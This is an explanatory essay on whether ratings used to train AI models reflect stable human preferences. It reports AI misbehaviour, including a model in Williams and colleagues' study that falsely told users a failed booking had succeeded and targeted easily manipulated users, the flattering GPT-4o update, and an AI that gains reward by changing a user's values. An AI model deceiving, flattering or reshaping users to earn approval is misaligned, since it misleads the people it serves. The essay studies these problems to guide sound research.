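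People gave their highest rating and their highest bid to the same model in 72.3 per cent of cases. Ratings and rankings, two ways of asking nearly the same question, agreed on the favourite in 68.8 per cent of cases. Stated and behavioural measures agreed in only about 30 to 39 per cent of cases, whereas picking at random among four models would produce 25 per cent agreement.

The agreement between stated measures fits the idea that a single preference lies behind the answers, but people gave those answers minutes apart and may have wanted to be consistent. The weak link between stated measures and behaviour is poor evidence against a single preference, because people chose which model to write to first after seeing only one reply from each, and they may write more to a model that keeps misunderstanding them.

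### The best case for each reading

The strongest support for the reflective reading comes from Kirk and colleagues, who trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on people's ratings from 2023. In 2025, the same people preferred the trained versions to the original model. A version trained on everyone's pooled ratings scored 4.3 points higher out of 100, and one that also adapted to each person's own ratings scored 5.8 points higher. The advantage extended to conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic the original study had not assigned. Pure guesswork in the 2023 ratings couldn't have produced this advantage. In addition, 92 per cent of people agreed that their 2023 descriptions of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences, although nearly half chose to edit them.

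However, most of what lasted seems to have been common to everyone. Adapting models to individuals added only about 1.5 points over pooled training. The trained models also wrote longer replies, and each extra 100 characters in an opening reply was associated with 57 per cent higher odds that people would choose it. A shared preference for longer replies is a stable cause of ratings, but it has little to do with the human values developers hope to learn about.

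The case for the formative model is strongest when a single judgment has to combine several good qualities. In the same data, after adjustment for length, each extra point on a ten-point scale for concrete and tailored content went with a rating 4.9 points higher. The increase was 2.3 points for flattery and agreement, and 1.1 for treating the user as a friend. The overall rating therefore looks like a total to which separate features contribute. But these are associations across many conversations, so individual raters may not have added up the features in their heads.

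In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a model in which people first evaluate the options by several standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, then weigh those evaluations against one another where they can, and finally decide. If this is right, the ratings for honesty could be reflective while the overall preference is formative. For a political question, a developer who trains one AI model for everybody also has to combine the judgments of people who weigh the standards differently. The result is a social choice, as the link between reward models and voting rules suggests.

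Some judgements seem to fit neither model. Tan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democracy while at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. A person may judge that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good. An interface that forces a choice will still record a preference. If the question is repeated, the person may give whichever answer the wording favours.

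Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a simpler case, an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it. Others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, so the difference in wording seems a bad reason for doubling the price. But that doesn't tell us which price is wrong. A formative equation could have weights that change with the question, but it would then no longer define a single construct that a developer could use elsewhere.

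The reflective model fits checkable quality well, and it fits taste when the ratings come from one person with a settled taste. It is a poor default for contested judgements. The choice of model matters most when the AI can affect the people whose ratings train it.

### What flattery does to a score

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a user values an AI model's advice. The user rates four things out of 100, and the developer weights them equally. The table shows the ratings at the start, after the model begins to flatter the user, and in a separate case where the model has changed what the user values.

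| Rating | At the start | After flattery | After a change in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Trustworthiness | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Wish to use it again | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Pleasantness | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Average | 60 | 62.5 | 70 |

On the reflective model, flattery has left the user's valuation of the advice unchanged, and the extra 10 points are an error. A plain average still rises by 2.5, but researchers can detect the error from the other three ratings, because with equal loadings a real rise of 2.5 should have raised all four ratings by 2.5. Such a mismatch could be chance in one user, but not in thousands.

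On the formative model, the construct is the weighted total, so by definition it has risen by .25 × 10, or 2.5, and none of that rise counts as error. The user may have answered every question accurately, because they do find the flattering model more pleasant. A developer who thinks this kind of pleasantness shouldn't count has to change the index, based on a judgement that comes from outside the formative model.

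In the last column, the AI has spent months persuading the user that reassurance matters more than accuracy. The user now values the AI's advice more because it is reassuring, and all four ratings rise. The reflective measurement is accurate. Whether the AI should have changed the user's values is still an open question, and it is outside the scope of both models.

The reflective model also doesn't protect against a bias that affects every rating equally. If flattery put the user in such a good mood that they added 10 points to everything, the ratings would match the last column exactly. Invariance tests have the same weakness.

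*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ratings moved unevenly. About 2,000 British adults talked with a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal activity so that it tried more or less hard to form a relationship with the user. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points higher for engagingness than the relationship-avoiding ones and 5.4 points higher for likeability, but the 0.2-point difference in helpfulness was not significant.

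Averaging these three ratings would put the relationship-seeking AI 4.3 points ahead. But if a single quality drove all three, with similar loadings, it would be hard to explain why only two of them moved. The ratings may instead measure two things, enjoyment and usefulness, and a reflective model could still fit each one.

### Is a flattered user like a tampered sensor?

Holding a lighter under a thermometer raises the reading but leaves the room cold. An AI that earns ratings through flattery can seem to do the same. The comparison holds only if the ratings measure something that exists apart from them and can be checked some other way.

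Checkable feedback meets both requirements. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on feedback from simulated users. Some users wanted to book a ticket and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to get good feedback by telling them that the booking had succeeded. This is clearly tampering, because no ticket had been booked.

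The comparison with a thermometer is weaker for a formative score, because the score is defined by its items and doesn't measure a separate quantity like temperature. An item can still be answered falsely, as when a patient underestimates how much wine they drink. But if a user does enjoy flattery, their high rating for pleasantness is accurate, and the dispute is about whether pleasantness belongs in the total.

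Changing someone's values is more like turning on a heater. The thermometer correctly shows that the room is warmer, but we may still object to the heater. A change in values is harder to judge than a change in temperature, because the person whose values have changed now judges the change by the new ones. Measuring a constructed preference is more like putting a warm thermometer in a single drop of water, which partly creates the temperature it shows. A question can similarly help create a preference that was barely there.

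Engineers can also check a suspect thermometer in melting ice, whose temperature they already know. To correct human feedback in the same way, a developer would need to know what at least some people truly value.

### Can anyone recover a true value from choices?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't reveal this. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The observed behaviour π satisfies

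p(R) = π

and many pairs of p and R give the same π. Suppose an annotator always chooses comforting replies over informative ones. They may want comfort and choose well. They may want information and always choose what they like least. Or they may want nothing and follow a habit. All three accounts predict the same choices for ever, so more data can't separate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, fails here because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. A believable explanation is longer because it has to describe several wants and a range of human mistakes. Reversing all the wants, and the planner to match, gives an explanation about as simple as the believable one.

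Developers of reward models avoid the problem by assuming that people more often choose what they value more. In the Bradley-Terry equation, the gap between two scores can be multiplied by a parameter β (beta), which represents how reliably people choose what they prefer. If reply A is worth 2 to a person, reply B is worth 1, and β is 1, the person chooses A 73 per cent of the time. The result is the same if A is worth –2, B is worth –1, and β is –1. Developers' assumption that β is positive is surely reasonable, but no set of choices could confirm it.

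Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption. They too see a likeness to a faulty sensor, comparing ignorance of the human reward function to a reward channel with unlimited corruption. Their conclusion is less bleak than the theorem may sound, because people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally and so must share some of the assumptions needed.

Tan and colleagues suggest one such assumption, resource rationality, which holds that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. If so, a choice made after long thought is better evidence of their values than a quick click. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply, partly because it treated human goals as roughly those of evolution. Tan's team relies instead on limits to human computation, which weakens that objection. But the proposal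 is still consistent with the theorem, since it adds a premise about people that their choices alone didn't supply.

More fundamentally, Infante and colleagues question whether people have settled preferences that their mistakes obscure. Many behavioural economists try to "purify" preferences by working out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell.

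Their example is Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings and none of his limitations. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how each snack would affect his health and pleasure, but no rule of reasoning determines how he should weigh the two. He could choose the more prominent snack, as Joe does, without making any error.

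The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that he really prefers fruit. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered that Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but might equally regret settling for fruit when he is in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which reaction reflects his true self doesn't help if his answer also depends on where he is. A user who enjoys flattery during a conversation and winces at it the next day is in a similar position. The second reaction may be better informed, but it isn't more genuine just because it came later.

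Later work is divided on preference purification. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends it by appealing to structural rather than procedural rationality, aiming to avoid relying on an inner agent. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result and distinguishes approaches by whether they insist that a person's welfare ranking stays the same across contexts or that the person's own choices have authority. The mug example shows why it is hard to insist on both.

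Infante's team accepts that people make mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. There is no such ranking for cake and fruit. This distinction resembles the one between checkable feedback and taste, so a developer can often correct feedback about a program but has no similar right to correct feedback about a joke.

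### Values that the AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, assume that people do have values at each moment, but that the AI's actions can affect those values. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would always want it.

The first exposure scores –100 by Bob's original values and converts him, and each later one scores +100 by his new values. After three steps the total is 100, and the best strategy for an AI trained on his reactions at each moment is to convert him. Each score in this example accurately measures what Bob values when he gives it.

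Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose instead.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores their earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early values |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on improving on that development |
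| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May permit little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later effects | Allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Often only inaction satisfies them all |

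They think ordinary training on human feedback is closest to final reward, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. If the reply has persuaded or flattered them, their judgement already reflects that influence. Initial reward can also produce bad results. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that optimized for his initial values would push him into that life and keep him in it.

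We may not be able to tell from the mathematics which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. For example, music lessons might turn a reluctant pupil into a keen musician. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

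Tan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, which the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A medical assistant would then aim to meet the standards of a good medical adviser, and patients' ratings wouldn't justify flattery. Somebody still has to find out which standards people accept, and people's answers may be as unstable or open to influence as any others. But if the standard is written down, people can at least see what counts toward the overall judgment and argue about it before training begins.

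### Higher ratings without a benefit

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), tests with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company released the update because the users had responded well, and began to withdraw it three days later. It had made several changes at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the new reward signal contributed.

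*PRISM-X* tests the effect of training more cleanly. On a ten-point scale, an AI grader scored the two models trained on ratings about half a point higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.6 points higher for trying to form a relationship. People rewarded both traits. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone was better off, but they warn that these traits may be harmful in the long run.

The four-week trial did measure wellbeing, and found no discernible benefit to psychological and social health from using the AI. Users of the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended. These versions' advantage in engagingness also fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 points by the twentieth. A developer who had collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated how much people would like the model later. However, the researchers set the model's behaviour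 directly rather than training it on the ratings.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed one AI model to take on different characters. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 per cent, and the most flattering version 8.7 per cent. In studies with about 400 people, users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

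Half of those people used the AI for feedback on emails they had written. Users rated the accurate version lower, but the final emails were not significantly better or worse with it. The emails were simple complaints, and another AI model graded them, so the study could easily have missed a small difference.

Other studies also find that people are drawn to AI that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, although such replies could worsen their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three AI systems, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful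 advice.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at real conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply to the same message.

Averages can also hide serious effects on a few people. Williams and colleagues made 2 per cent of their simulated users easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognize these users and encourage their harmful habits, while it behaved properly with everyone else. If each of these users raised their rating by 10 points, the overall average would rise by 0.2 points. Vulnerable users may be harder to recognize in real life, and the simulation can't show how common they are.

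Training on approval increased flattery, flattery increased approval, and approval was not reliably associated with a benefit. These findings are fairly consistent with each other, but they come from different studies. None of the experiments trained a model on real users' ratings and then checked whether the same users were better off.

### Studies that could decide

A useful study would ask people to rate the same replies at least four times. With three waves, Heise's method has three correlations and three unknowns, so it fits any plausible data and can't be tested. Four waves give six correlations for four unknowns. With the reliability of .72 and the stability of .83 from the earlier example, the method predicts a correlation of .72 × .83³, or about .41, between the first and fourth waves. A clearly higher correlation, such as .50, would suggest that people's ratings fluctuate around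 a lasting level instead of drifting away from it.

A lasting level in a person's ratings is equally consistent with a single value and a stable total. To tell these apart, researchers need several ratings in every wave, to see whether a person's ratings move together. The four-week trial nearly had the right design, with three ratings in each of twenty sessions. But each session was a new conversation, so a change in someone's ratings may come from the conversation rather than the person. Repeating a few of the same replies in every session would help.

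Researchers could also try to change one indicator by adding a compliment to randomly chosen replies, leaving the rest of each reply unchanged, and seeing which ratings move. If only pleasantness rises, the rise would count as bias under a reflective model with similar loadings. Correcting a factual error in the same reply should then improve all the ratings, if they all reflect the reply's quality and annotators can recognize the error. Repeating the ratings later would also test a network model, in which a rise in pleasantness gradually raises trust. If the compliment raised every rating at once, the result would be harder to interpret. That case is best tested on replies with a known number of mistakes.

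The third requirement is behaviour or another outcome that the developer holds out of training. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the ability to predict actual choices as one sign of a genuine preference. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) recommends asking willing users again days or weeks later, and at first using their answers only for evaluation. Starting with evaluation matters because an AI trained on the follow-up answers could learn to influence those too.

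Researchers could then apply VanderWeele's test of the reflective model by checking whether the ratings relate to the outcome in proportion to their loadings. With two or more outcomes, they could also check the formative model's rule of equal ratios.

Only some outcomes are suitable for checking human feedback. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), people who liked more of an AI's writing prompts reported a better experience (a rank correlation of .33), but the number they liked was not significantly related to changes in their life satisfaction. A few writing prompts are unlikely to change how satisfied someone is with life. Return visits are a worse choice, since people in the four-week trial grew more attached to the AI while feeling less understood by it. Better checks include whether the ticket exists, whether the program still works, or whether a user makes the same decision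 after a month without the AI.

Such a break could also help show whether flattery had changed people's values or only their ratings. Researchers would randomly assign people to a flattering or an ordinary AI for a month, withdraw both, and later have everyone rate replies from an unfamiliar system. If the groups no longer differed, the flattery had probably affected only the ratings people gave while they were being flattered. If the flattered group now preferred reassurance everywhere, including in decisions made without AI, their values had probably changed. Researchers could ask them whether they welcomed the change, but Bob would also say yes to that question. Asking them before the month began would give their earlier selves the final say, as the initial-reward objective does.
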